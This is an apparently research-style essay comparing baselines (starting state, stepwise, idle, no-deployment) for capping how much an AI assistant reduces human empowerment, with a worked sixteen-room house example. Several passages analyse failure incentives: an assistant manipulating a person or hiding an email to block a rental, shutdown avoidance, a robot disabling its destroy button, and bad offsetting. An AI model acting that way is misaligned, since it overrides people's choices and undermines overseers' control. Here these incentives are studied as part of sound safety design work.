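# Choosing the baseline against which loss of human empowerment is measured

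## Why a limit on lost empowerment needs a reference point

Empowerment is a measure of how much someone's own actions can determine what happens next. Designers of AI assistants have adopted the idea from research on artificial agents because an assistant can estimate how much control a person has without first guessing what the person wants. Empowerment can be used as a goal, where the assistant tries to make the people around it as empowered as possible. It can also be used as a limit, where the assistant, whatever its task, must not reduce a person's empowerment, or not by more than a set amount.

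Anyone who sets a limit on lost empowerment has to choose a baseline, which is the state or course of events with which the actual one is compared. A person's control over their surroundings changes for many reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as weather, illness, other people and the person's own decisions. The choice of baseline determines which changes count against the assistant. Most candidate baselines come from work on impact measures, which reduce an AI system's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires.

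### Empowerment and its loss

The measure dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a utility function for agents with no particular task. One of their starting points was the board game Othello, where players do better on average the more moves they have open. Counting moves is not quite enough, though. Several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. So they borrowed a quantity from information theory. Think of a sequence of actions as a message that the agent sends into the world, and of what it senses some steps later as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

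empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that S carries about A. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what it senses. When each action sequence has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. A person who can choose among sixteen rooms has 4 bits of empowerment, a person who can choose among eight has 3, and a person confined to one room has none.

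Mutual information depends on what follows from each action and on how often the agent takes it. Capacity is the maximum over those frequencies, so it depends only on what follows from each action. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) apply the measure to a person whose surroundings include a robot, and they stress that it concerns potential actions. In their illustration, an agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump off a cliff, and still never jump.

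Some recent work on assistants leaves the maximum out of the definition of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's next H actions and the state H steps later, given how the person, the assistant and everyone else actually behave. The measure comes from earlier assistance papers by Du and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues.

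The two versions can give very different values. Someone who visits sixteen rooms equally often has 4 bits on either definition. Someone who could enter any of the sixteen, but spends nine tenths of the time in the study and divides the rest evenly among the other fifteen, has 4 bits of capacity but only about 0.86 bits of effective empowerment. Someone who never leaves the study has zero effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues explain their version with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. That intuition seems to fit capacity better than their formula, since a key that nobody ever uses adds nothing to the mutual information under actual behaviour. A limit based on the effective version can therefore count a mere change of habit as a loss.

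Loss itself is a subtraction:

empowerment loss = empowerment under the baseline − empowerment in fact

Yang and colleagues measure lost empowerment for a bystander, someone the assistant is not serving. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, discounting later steps, once under a reference policy (a rule of behaviour that stands in for the assistant) and once under the trained assistant. They then subtract the second total from the first. A positive result means the assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to that reference.

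A designer can limit the loss of empowerment by capping it at a fixed number of bits or by penalising it. The impact-measure literature mostly uses penalties. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the deviation from the baseline, multiplied by a weight, from the task reward. They find hard constraints too rigid for general use. For example, an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, even if its owner wants one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that caps and penalties are closely related. The weight on a penalty acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the number that makes a penalised problem and a capped one have the same solution.

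### Why a maximiser can do without one

Suppose an assistant has three actions available, which would leave a person with 4, 3 and 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment takes the action that leaves 4. Now subtract some baseline B from each figure. The values become 4 − B, 3 − B and 2 − B, and the ranking and the gaps between the values stay as they were. In symbols,

argmax over a of [E(a) − B] = argmax over a of E(a)

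whenever B is the same for every action a. The maximiser has no use for B.

With a cap, the baseline affects which actions are allowed, even when the actions themselves stay the same. Suppose no action may leave the person more than 1 bit below the baseline. If the baseline is 3 bits, all three actions are allowed. If it is 4 bits, only the actions that leave 4 and 3 bits are allowed. If it is 5 bits, only the action that leaves 4 bits is allowed.

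The most developed example of the maximising approach is an objective that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have set out in two versions. In the newer one, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build up a person's power from goals instead of from channel capacity. For each goal the person might have, they compute a capability C, roughly the discounted probability that the person attains it, given how people pursuing that goal tend to behave and how the robot behaves. They then combine the goals into one number:

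individual power = log₂ of the sum over goals of C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over chancy ones; the suggested value is 2. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain, the result is log₂ k, the same as empowerment in the deterministic case. Further formulas combine the power of different people, with extra weight on those who have least, and then combine present with future power. The robot chooses actions at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value and β sets how strongly the robot favours higher values.

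In this construction, a delay that discounts every goal alike subtracts the same constant from the value of every action. The constant cancels, so, as Heitzig and Potham note, the robot's relative preference among its actions does not change. Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed the older version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, to have a similar property. Multiplying everyone's chances of attaining their goals by a common factor should leave the robot's policy unchanged. With ζ = 2, halving all those chances takes 2 bits from each person, and the policy stays the same. A maximiser can be indifferent to such a loss when none of its actions would avoid it, but whoever enforces a limit has to decide whether those 2 bits count towards it.

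Maximising the 2025 objective produced helpful behaviour in Heitzig and Potham's small gridworld test. A locked door stood between a simulated person and their destination, and the robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

But maximising aggregate empowerment does not guarantee any particular person's empowerment. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and their empowerment is combined using the formula in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, with its parameter for aversion to inequality set to 1. If one person loses their only bit, no gain to just one of the others can make up for it, but gains to both can. If both rise from 1 bit to 3, the aggregate goes up even though the third person now has no choice. (This example applies the paper's formula but is not taken from the paper.) A per-person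 limit would rule this out, provided the baseline includes the third person's bit. Also, most assistants have some other job, such as writing code or booking travel, and their owners want empowerment as a side condition.

The 2026 paper also suggests constraints for a system that optimises something else, and each of them uses a reference point. The system could be required never to let long-term human power decrease, or never to let it fall below its value at the start. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a requirement may be impossible to meet. In an appendix they offer another rule, which permits an action if the long-term power expected after it is at least what people would have if their present power stayed constant. They use the same measure of power throughout, but they need a comparison to limit its loss, which they did not need to maximise it.

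What about a price instead of a cap? Here the baseline can vanish again. If an assistant receives its task reward R minus λ times the loss, then

R − λ(B − E) = (R + λE) − λB

and when B is fixed the last term is the same whatever the assistant does. A plain linear price on lost empowerment is a reward for empowerment under another name. The baseline starts to matter once there is a cap, or once gains above the baseline earn nothing, or if the assistant's own earlier actions can move the baseline. Practical proposals nearly always have at least one of these features, but it is worth checking, because a designer who believes they have built a limit may have built a maximiser.

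### What to settle before choosing a baseline

Some apparent disagreements about the baseline are really about how to measure empowerment in the two cases being compared. Three settings come up often.

The horizon is how far ahead the measure extends. Salge and Polani call it "the central free parameter" of the computation. Yang and colleagues use three steps in all their experiments, on five-by-five grids. If a person needs five steps to reach the far wing of a house, a three-step measure leaves the wing out, so an assistant that locks it causes no measured loss under any baseline. A short horizon can also count a long-term gain as a loss. Salge and Polani observe that a robot with a short horizon may stop a bullet or a fall, but would need a far longer one to deal with things that people dislike now and benefit from later. They compare this to environmental laws, which restrict what people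 may do today to limit damage in the long run.

Discounting creates a gradual horizon by giving goals less weight the longer they take to reach. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Heitzig and Potham used in their gridworld, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps counts for about 0.90 of a goal already attained, and one a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37. Whoever sets the limit should use the same horizon for the baseline as for the actual course, or the difference between the two will combine the assistant's effect with the effect of using different horizons.

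A measure can count only losses of empowerment, or it can count any change. Krakovna and colleagues call the first the truncated difference, max(d, 0), and the second the absolute difference, |d|, where d is the drop from the baseline. If an assistant opens up a second house of sixteen rooms, the person's empowerment rises from 4 bits to 5, so the truncated difference is 0 and the absolute difference is 1. The truncated difference is the natural choice for a limit on lost empowerment because it ignores gains. The absolute difference has some appeal for a designer who distrusts large effects in general, but it also discourages good ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant's control system that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide for free but would be penalized for doing so.

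The measured loss also depends on when one truncates the gains. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues compares how easily an agent can reach each state, drops the gains state by state, and then averages. Empowerment adds up the options first. Suppose an assistant locks eight of a person's sixteen rooms and opens eight new ones. The person still has sixteen rooms, or 4 bits of empowerment, so the empowerment loss is zero. If each of the twenty-four rooms is treated as a state that is either reachable or not, relative reachability gives a loss of eight in twenty-four, or one third. A person who was fond of the old rooms will prefer relative reachability here. No choice of baseline fixes this problem, because empowerment counts options without regard to which ones they are.

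The hardest setting to choose is what to assume the assistant will do afterwards. Suppose an assistant holds the key to an open door with eight of the sixteen rooms behind it. How empowered the person is now depends on whether we assume the assistant will lock the door.

In the same house, the person's empowerment varies with what the assistant will do and how empowerment is measured. If the assistant will do nothing, the door stays open and the person has 4 bits. If it is about to lock the door before the person can get through, they have 3. If it will toss a coin to decide, the person is sure of access to eight rooms and has an even chance of access to the other eight. The 2026 formula, with ζ = 2, each room as a goal and no discounting, then gives a sum of 8 × 1 + 8 × ¼ = 10, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3 bits. A worst-case measure would give 3 bits even if the assistant does not intend to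 lock the door.

Researchers make different assumptions about what the assistant does after its current action. Turner and colleagues, in their work on impact measures, assume that it does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues think this has serious drawbacks, because many sensible actions make sense only as part of a series. For example, an agent that is assumed to do nothing after it jumps cannot prepare to land. They would prefer to try other assumptions, such as that the assistant continues with its current policy. Under that assumption, the loss in the door example can appear as soon as the assistant adopts a policy of locking the door, before anything has happened that the person could notice.

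Heitzig and Potham compute the person's power from what the robot will actually do, but they model the person as expecting the worst action that the robot has not bindingly ruled out. A person who expects to find the door locked may not bother to walk there, and so has less power even if the robot would have left it open. A binding promise not to lock the door therefore raises the person's power, which gives the robot a reason to make such promises, as Heitzig and Potham intend. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they add the option of assuming that the robot may at some point break down and do nothing, or become corrupt and work against human power. If the robot broke down, the person could still use an open door, but not a locked one to which the robot held the key.

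Changing an assumption about another party's behaviour can change how an agent acts. Salge and Polani describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that tried to preserve its own empowerment. Its model treated all of the human player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. When the designers changed only this forecast, by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would not take an action that destroyed the companion, it became less inclined to flee. The roles are reversed compared with an assistant and a person, but the mathematics is the same.

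### The sixteen-room house

With those settings fixed, a small invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Its arithmetic follows from the definitions above, not from any of the papers.

A person lives in a house with sixteen rooms. Their empowerment at any step is log₂ of the number of rooms open to them at that step, so they start with 4 bits. Only losses count, and because the measure covers only the present step, no forecast of the assistant's later behaviour enters into it. Then three things happen:

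- At step 1 a flood makes half the rooms unusable. Eight remain, or 3 bits. At the same step the assistant wedges a door, with no immediate effect.
- At step 2 the person lets half of the remaining rooms to a tenant. Four remain, or 2 bits.
- At step 3 the wedged door jams and shuts off half of what is left. Two rooms remain, or 1 bit.

If the assistant had been idle throughout, the flood would still have happened and the person would still have rented out half the house, but no door would have jammed. The person would have ended with four rooms, or 2 bits of empowerment. If there had been no assistant, the person would have hired a caretaker, who would have stopped the flood. The person would still have rented out half the house, and would have ended with eight rooms, or 3 bits.

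Each of the main baselines is one of these courses or a variation on it. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the assistant was deployed. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the deployed assistant had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the assistant had skipped only its latest action. The no-deployment baseline is the world as it would be if nobody had ever introduced the assistant, including whatever people would have used instead. This differs from a world with an idle assistant because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. In the house, nobody hired the caretaker because the assistant was there.

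| Course of events | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Loss at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 4 bits | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Starting-state baseline | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 bits |
| No-deployment baseline | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Initial inaction baseline | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Stepwise inaction baseline, without rollouts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row has a zero even though the assistant wedged the door, because it did so at step 1 and the damage came later. By step 3, the damage was already on its way, and doing nothing then would not have prevented it. Doing nothing at step 1 would have helped, but the door still worked at that point, so there was no loss to record. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what follows if the assistant does nothing from a given state onwards, so that the comparison at step 1 can include the jammed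 door.

Depending on the baseline, the measured loss from the same assistant in the same house ranges from zero to 3 of the person's original 4 bits. If the cap is 1 bit, the assistant exceeds it at step 2 under the starting-state baseline, at step 3 under the no-deployment baseline, and never under either inaction baseline.

The choice of unit also matters. Counted in rooms, the flood took eight, the letting four and the door two. Measured in bits, each took exactly one, because each halved the number of rooms that were left. Heitzig and Potham give a reasonable justification for using the logarithm, deriving it from requirements that include a person's power over two independent parts of the world adding up. However, the order of events changes how many rooms the assistant's door shuts off, and a measure in bits doesn't reflect this.

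Four tests show how baselines differ, and the house example can illustrate each one. Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds for two of the tests, interference and offsetting, and attribute both faults to the choice of baseline. They also show why the stepwise baseline needs rollouts to handle delayed effects.

- Delayed effects are consequences that appear some steps after the action that caused them. The question is whether the jammed door ever counts against the assistant that wedged it.
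- Interference means blocking changes that nature or other people bring about, in order to keep the world close to the baseline. An assistant that stopped the person from finding a tenant, so as to keep the number of open rooms up, would be interfering.
- Offsetting means undoing one's own earlier effects to get back to the baseline. Taking the wedge out at step 2 would be welcome. If the assistant's task had been to dry out the flooded rooms, letting the water back in afterwards would not be.
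- The person's own changes are the reductions that people choose for themselves. The person let those rooms on purpose and presumably wanted the rent, yet the letting makes up one of the 3 bits in the starting-state row. It drops out of the other rows only because the person would have let half the house in those courses too. If the assistant had talked them into it, the letting would be missing from the idle course and would count as a loss there as well.

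## Comparing with the state at deployment

The simplest baseline is a measurement that someone takes on the first day and never revises. Let s₀ be the state of the world when the assistant goes into service, sₜ the state t steps later, and E(s) the person's empowerment in state s. Then

empowerment loss at step t = max(E(s₀) − E(sₜ), 0)

and a limit keeps this at or below some number of bits at every step. In the house, E(s₀) is 4 bits for good. Similar comparisons still appear in new work. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment for someone who takes advice from an AI. It starts from what the person could have attained alone at the outset and subtracts the value, by their original goals, of the course they are now on.

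### What speaks for a fixed starting point

Every other baseline in the house table describes events that did not happen, so somebody has to model them. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, gave the agent in their experiments a perfect model of its environment to work out what inaction would have led to. The starting state can be observed and recorded. The owner can count the open rooms on the first day and again later, although estimating empowerment still requires some idea of what the person can do from a given state.

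A fixed baseline also never shifts to include damage already done. The door that the assistant wedged at step 1 counts against it at step 3, and would still count if it took a hundred steps to jam. An assistant that foresees the jam therefore has a reason not to wedge the door, and a reason to remove the wedge if it already has. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) makes the related point that the starting-state baseline avoids a conflict between penalising delayed effects and discouraging agents from undoing their own useful work. However, the loss registers only when it occurs, so someone has to keep measuring after the assistant's last day.

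The third argument is that the world at deployment is already roughly how people want it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expected side effects to be bad on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the idea into an algorithm. Suppose a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been walking about for some time, and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole. Most ways of crossing the room carelessly would have broken it, so Alice probably cares about vases. Formally, the robot considers possible reward functions θ, adds up the probability of every history that could have led to the observed state, and picks

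θ* = argmax over θ of p(s₀ | θ)

Shah and colleagues use the starting state as evidence about preferences rather than as a baseline. The difference matters in one of their experiments, where a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. An agent penalized for any deviation from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Their own algorithm left the train alone. It gave no weight to the train's exact position, because that position did not help explain the state the robot had found. But for this the robot needed hand-coded features and a known model of how the world changes, and much of the appeal of a fixed starting point was that it required no such model.

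The argument has another weakness when applied to empowerment. How many rooms a person has on the first day depends on what they could afford as well as what they wanted. If they later build a wing with sixteen more rooms, their empowerment rises from 4 bits to 5. If the assistant then locked the whole wing, the measured loss would be zero, because the person would be back at the 4 bits they started with.

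### How the rule leads to interference

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call the starting state an obvious candidate for a baseline but note that it can penalise an agent for the movement of a clock's hands. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent held to the initial state would resist all change, including changes made by other agents. Agents in gridworld tests have behaved this way. The house example, here with a cap of 1 bit, shows how this happens.

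At step 1 the flood takes the person from 4 bits to 3. The loss is 1 bit and the assistant is already at its limit, although the door it wedged still works. (With a cap of zero it would be in breach whatever it did, which is the kind of infeasibility that Heitzig and Potham warn about.)

At step 2 a tenant writes to ask about renting four of the eight remaining rooms. If the person agrees, four rooms stay open and the loss is 2 bits. To stay within the cap, the assistant could dry out the flooded rooms before the tenant moves in. Twelve rooms would then stay open, the loss would be about 0.4 bits, and everyone would be pleased. If it can't dry them out, it has to stop the rental. It might lose the tenant's email, tell the tenant that the rooms are damp, or keep bringing up stories about bad tenants until the person gives up the idea.

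If the letting goes ahead anyway, the assistant exceeds its cap. The jammed door at step 3 then doesn't count further against it if the designer treats a breach as yes-or-no. So the cap restricts the assistant most when the person makes a choice of their own, and no longer restricts it by the time the assistant itself causes damage.

A penalty per bit doesn't help much. Suppose the designer subtracts λ from the assistant's reward for each bit of loss at each step, and the tenancy lasts twelve steps. Letting the rooms then reduces the assistant's reward by 12λ. If hiding the email reduces its task reward by 2 units, the assistant gets more reward by hiding the email whenever λ is above 1/6. A longer tenancy lowers that threshold.

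More generally, a linear penalty with a fixed baseline is equivalent to a reward for empowerment, except where gains above the baseline earn nothing. Here that exception matters only while the person has more than 4 bits, and from the flood onwards they have fewer. The assistant is then in practice maximising their empowerment, with the task as a competing aim. Krakovna and colleagues expect maximising empowerment to encourage interference too.

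### Why a vase is easier to protect than a choice

An agent that overprotects vases is a nuisance, but people seldom want their vases broken. People do want to use their options, and using one often closes others. Someone who can rent any one of sixteen flats has 4 bits of empowerment until they sign a binding lease, and none afterwards. Under the starting-state baseline, signing counts as a loss of 4 bits, so a rule meant to protect the person's choices would stop them from signing.

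In online comments on proposals to build AI around human empowerment, Stephen Zhao notes that people sometimes want to commit to something and accept what follows, even if it leaves them less empowered. His examples are tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He also notes that an assistant with a long enough horizon would never let anyone spend money, since money in the bank keeps more options open than whatever it could buy.

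The same thing happened in an experiment that Du and colleagues (2020) describe in *AvE*. Twenty people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, helped by a software copilot that could override their controls. In one condition, the copilot's reward included a small bonus for a rough stand-in for empowerment, which measured how widely the craft's final positions would vary under random play. With this bonus, the share of successful landings rose from 17 to 33 per cent. When the bonus was too large, though, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can still reach many more positions than one that has landed. The experiment had no baseline, but a limit enforced by a penalty works much like this bonus once a person has fallen below their starting level.

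In the house example, the assistant does better by blocking the letting even if the measure looks far enough ahead to count the freedom to let rooms as an option. After the flood, the person can keep all eight rooms and be in any of them, or let four and be in any of the other four. That makes twelve outcomes, or about 3.6 bits. If the assistant blocks the letting, eight outcomes remain, or 3 bits. If the person signs the lease, four remain, or 2 bits. Blocking therefore counts as a loss of about 0.6 bits, while the person's own decision to let counts as a loss of about 1.6.

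Heitzig and Potham get a milder result from their maximising objective. Their robot asks for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order, partly because the order might be a mistake and partly because delay keeps the person in charge for longer. In their example, where the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot waits until it has heard the order twice. It then obeys, because a person whose orders are never carried out cannot attain the goals behind them. But this robot commits to a procedure before any order arrives, and the objective scores that procedure by what it lets the person attain. A limit that compares the world after the order with the world at deployment would still count obedience as a loss.

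### Comparing with the current state

One possible repair is to move the reference point along with the world and compare each new state with the one just before it:

loss from step t to step t + 1 = max(E(sₜ) − E(sₜ₊₁), 0)

Heitzig and Potham mention a possible constraint that human power must never decrease, which is this rule with a cap of zero.

The change weakens the incentive to interfere when the designer penalizes each bit of lost empowerment. The assistant receives the penalty for the letting once, at the step where it happens, rather than at every step of the tenancy. Hiding the tenant's email would then benefit the assistant only if λ were above 2, compared with 1/6 before. The change works less well with a cap. The person loses exactly 1 bit at each step in the house, so a cap of 1 bit per step would let them go from 4 bits to none in four steps. Any cap tight enough to prevent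 that would also rule out the letting.

Turner raised a different objection in the discussion below Vika's post. He likes this baseline and keeps coming back to it, but he thinks it creates "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". In the baseline state, the agent is running and could go on running. If it lets someone switch it off, it loses nearly everything it could have achieved, and the measure records a very large drop.

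Turner had in mind measures of the agent's own abilities, but the objection also applies to a person's empowerment to the extent that the person relies on the assistant. Suppose the assistant runs a lift to sixteen extra rooms, so that the person has 5 bits of empowerment while the assistant is on and 4 when it is off. Switching it off is a loss of 1 bit compared with the current state. Compared with the state at deployment, it is no loss if the person can still do unaided what they could do then, though skills may fade with disuse. On this point, the original rule is better than the repaired one.

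Heitzig and Potham prove something similar for their maximiser. In their model, the person has more power while the robot helps, and the robot controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. For most parameter settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless its help makes too much difference or it expects people to press the buttons too often. A ban on any decrease in human power would give a robot the same reason to disable the destroy button, since destroying the robot would permanently reduce the person's power.

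### Resetting the starting state at intervals

A designer could also keep the starting-state baseline and take a fresh measurement now and then. The table shows the loss in bits under each schedule in the house, if nothing further happens at step 4.

| Fresh measurement | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
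| After step 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| After every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reset after step 2 gives the ideal result only by lucky timing. The new baseline is 2 bits, so the measured loss at step 3 is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the loss from the jammed door. The 2 bits lost earlier, one to the flood and one to the letting, no longer count. If the reset came one step later, the loss from the door wouldn't count either, because a reset excludes all earlier losses, no matter who caused them.

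The reset after step 2 does not remove the reason to interfere either, because the loss had already reached 2 bits at step 2. An assistant with a cap of 1 bit would have had to block the letting before the reset. With more frequent resets, the person's choices count against the assistant for less time, but so does the damage the assistant itself causes. Each reset also renews the allowance, so a cap of 1 bit with monthly resets would permit the loss of all 4 bits in four months.

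Vika proposes restarting an inaction baseline whenever the agent earns its task reward. She adds that this would still need inaction rollouts at each reset to catch delayed effects. Without them, an inaction baseline restarted after step 2 would miss the jammed door, as the stepwise baseline does, because the wedge would already be in place. A new starting-state measurement taken at the same moment does catch the jam, because it records that the door was open.

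### Where the rule is good enough

Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, set this baseline aside because the stagnation it produces seems undesirable in the real world. That is a fair objection for a general-purpose assistant, but the baseline works well for jobs where only the assistant changes anything. In those jobs, the world at deployment is the same as the world would be if the assistant had stayed idle. The starting-state baseline therefore gives the same answer as the initial inaction baseline, and nobody has to model events that never happened. Krakovna and colleagues likewise find that penalties based on the starting state work well where the agent is the only source of change.

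An assistant that reorganises someone's files overnight comes close to this. The job is short, the disk does not change by itself, and nobody else is logged in. If the owner could open a folder in the evening but can't in the morning, the assistant is almost certainly to blame. This assumes that the owner doesn't act during the night either, since they might delete folders on purpose. The faster other things change relative to the size of the cap, the shorter the job must be. In the house example, the flood alone used up a cap of 1 bit at the first step.

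## Comparing with an assistant that has been idle since the start

Where other things do change, the designer can let the baseline change along with them. The method is to simulate the world from the moment of deployment, with the assistant in place but doing nothing, and to compare it with the real world at the same time step:

empowerment loss at step t = max(E(iₜ) − E(sₜ), 0)

Here iₜ is the state that the simulation reaches after t idle steps. Naiff and Goel write it as t applications of the idle action to the starting state, and it is a random variable wherever chance plays a part. (Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a slightly different comparison, with a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on.)

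*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) builds the method into an algorithm. Whenever the agent acts, a reference copy takes the idle action in a parallel world that began in the same state. The algorithm checks how well each could do on possible future tasks. In most runs the agent had no perfect model of idling, so it estimated the effects from the times it had idled and assumed no change where it had never tried. The results were similar to those with a perfect model.

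A gridworld has a "stay put" action, but a real assistant may not have an obvious equivalent. An idle chatbot could return an empty reply. An idle heating controller could hold the last setting or turn the heating off, and the choice makes a large difference in winter. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents, specifies the idle action in the contract. This prevents the operator from seeing the charge first and then picking whichever default makes the agent's effects look smallest. A limit on lost empowerment also needs its idle action fixed in advance.

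### What drops out of the comparison

In the house example, the flood and the letting also happen when the assistant has been idle since the start, so they cancel, and the only loss is the 1 bit from the door that jams at step 3. Even a cap of half a bit would bind only on the door. The assistant no longer gains anything by hiding the tenant's email. This baseline also captures the jam eventually without an inaction rollout, because nobody wedged the door in the simulated house.

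Gridworld tests support this. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised for lost options relative to the starting state took the sushi off the belt, while agents with the idle baseline left it alone. In the 2020 experiments, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with the idle baseline. When a neural network approximated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the idle baseline.

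The 2020 paper also defines interference formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effects term remains. If some policy then scores better than idling, the term creates a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their term creates no such reason, provided nothing in the environment is random. The empowerment formula above also passes this test, because an idle assistant has a loss of zero at every step and no loss can be lower.

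But an assistant usually has a task. Suppose the wedge saves it some work. It can then leave the wedge in with no measured loss by stopping the person from letting rooms. The person has eight rooms at step 2, and the jam halves them to four, the same number as on the idle course. The assistant has made up for the rooms it shut with rooms the person wanted to let. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for the podcast AXRP, raised the general problem that the definition specifies which policy should rank first when there is no task, but leaves the order of the others open. Krakovna agreed that this needs work.

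### Offsetting, good and bad

The assistant incurs a 1-bit penalty at every step until someone frees the jammed door, so it has a continuing reason to free it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts this repetition as a fault, and prefers the stepwise baseline partly because that baseline penalises each action once. The repetition seems useful for a jammed door, but whether it is useful in general depends on what the assistant would be undoing.

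The standard example of this baseline failing is a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for doing so. Because the vase breaks in the idle baseline, saving it makes the real world differ from the baseline at every remaining step, and the agent incurs a penalty for the difference. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

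In the standard example where this baseline works well, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the hall. If the agent had been idle, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would not have broken, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the saved vase, which is a consequence of completing the task and probably the reason anyone set it, from the open door, which was only a means to an end. A baseline that compares states doesn't capture this difference, so the idle baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo both.

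Naiff and Goel think that a little short-term offsetting is often welcome and seldom does much harm, but that undoing an old change can hurt people who have since made plans around it. Suppose the assistant blocked a staircase two years ago and the person has since built a study in the space. Clearing the staircase would bring the house closer to how it would be if the assistant had stayed idle, but it would destroy the study. The risk is greatest when a designer adds the limit to an assistant that has been running for some time without one, because all its past effects then become candidates for reversal at once.

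### When only losses count

Much of the bad offsetting goes away if gains are not penalized. Suppose the assistant's job is to dry the eight flooded rooms, and it finishes at step 2, as the person rents out four others. Twelve rooms are then open, or about 3.6 bits, against 2 bits if the assistant had stayed idle. The absolute difference is 1.6 bits per step, which the assistant can bring to zero by letting the water back in. The truncated difference is already zero, so the assistant has no reason to flood the rooms again.

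The vase experiments mostly support this. Every penalty on absolute differences led to offsetting. Penalties on losses alone avoided it only if they ignored how long a state takes to reach; when they counted that time, the agent still put the vase back. Krakovna explained on AXRP that relative reachability treats "the vase is broken" as one more state the agent might want to reach. That state takes a few steps longer to reach once the vase is off the belt, which counts as a small loss. Empowerment adds up the options before comparing, so saving the vase should normally count as a gain.

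Counting only losses still penalizes work that is meant to close options. Suppose an owner would never have found a tenant alone and asks the assistant to find one. There would be no tenant if the assistant had stayed idle, so the lease counts as a loss of 1 bit for as long as it lasts. If the owner pays the assistant when the lease is signed, the assistant has a reason to drive the tenant out afterwards, because that would end the loss.

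This baseline also creates a new problem, because the assistant's credit for earlier help can offset later harm. Suppose the assistant stops the flood. The person has 4 bits at step 1 and, after renting out half the house, 3 bits at step 2. If the assistant then jams half the remaining rooms, the person has 2 bits, the same as if the assistant had been idle from the start.

| What the assistant does | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Loss at step 3 | Rise in the gap at step 3 |
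|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bits | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedges the door | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stops the flood, then jams half the rooms | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Wedges the door and blocks the letting | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 bit |

An assistant that has saved people from one loss of empowerment can then impose another, as long as they end up no worse off than if it had been idle from the start. This is acceptable if the limit is only meant to guarantee that outcome. Most people would want more, because the assistant's earlier help doesn't entitle it to take something else away from them.

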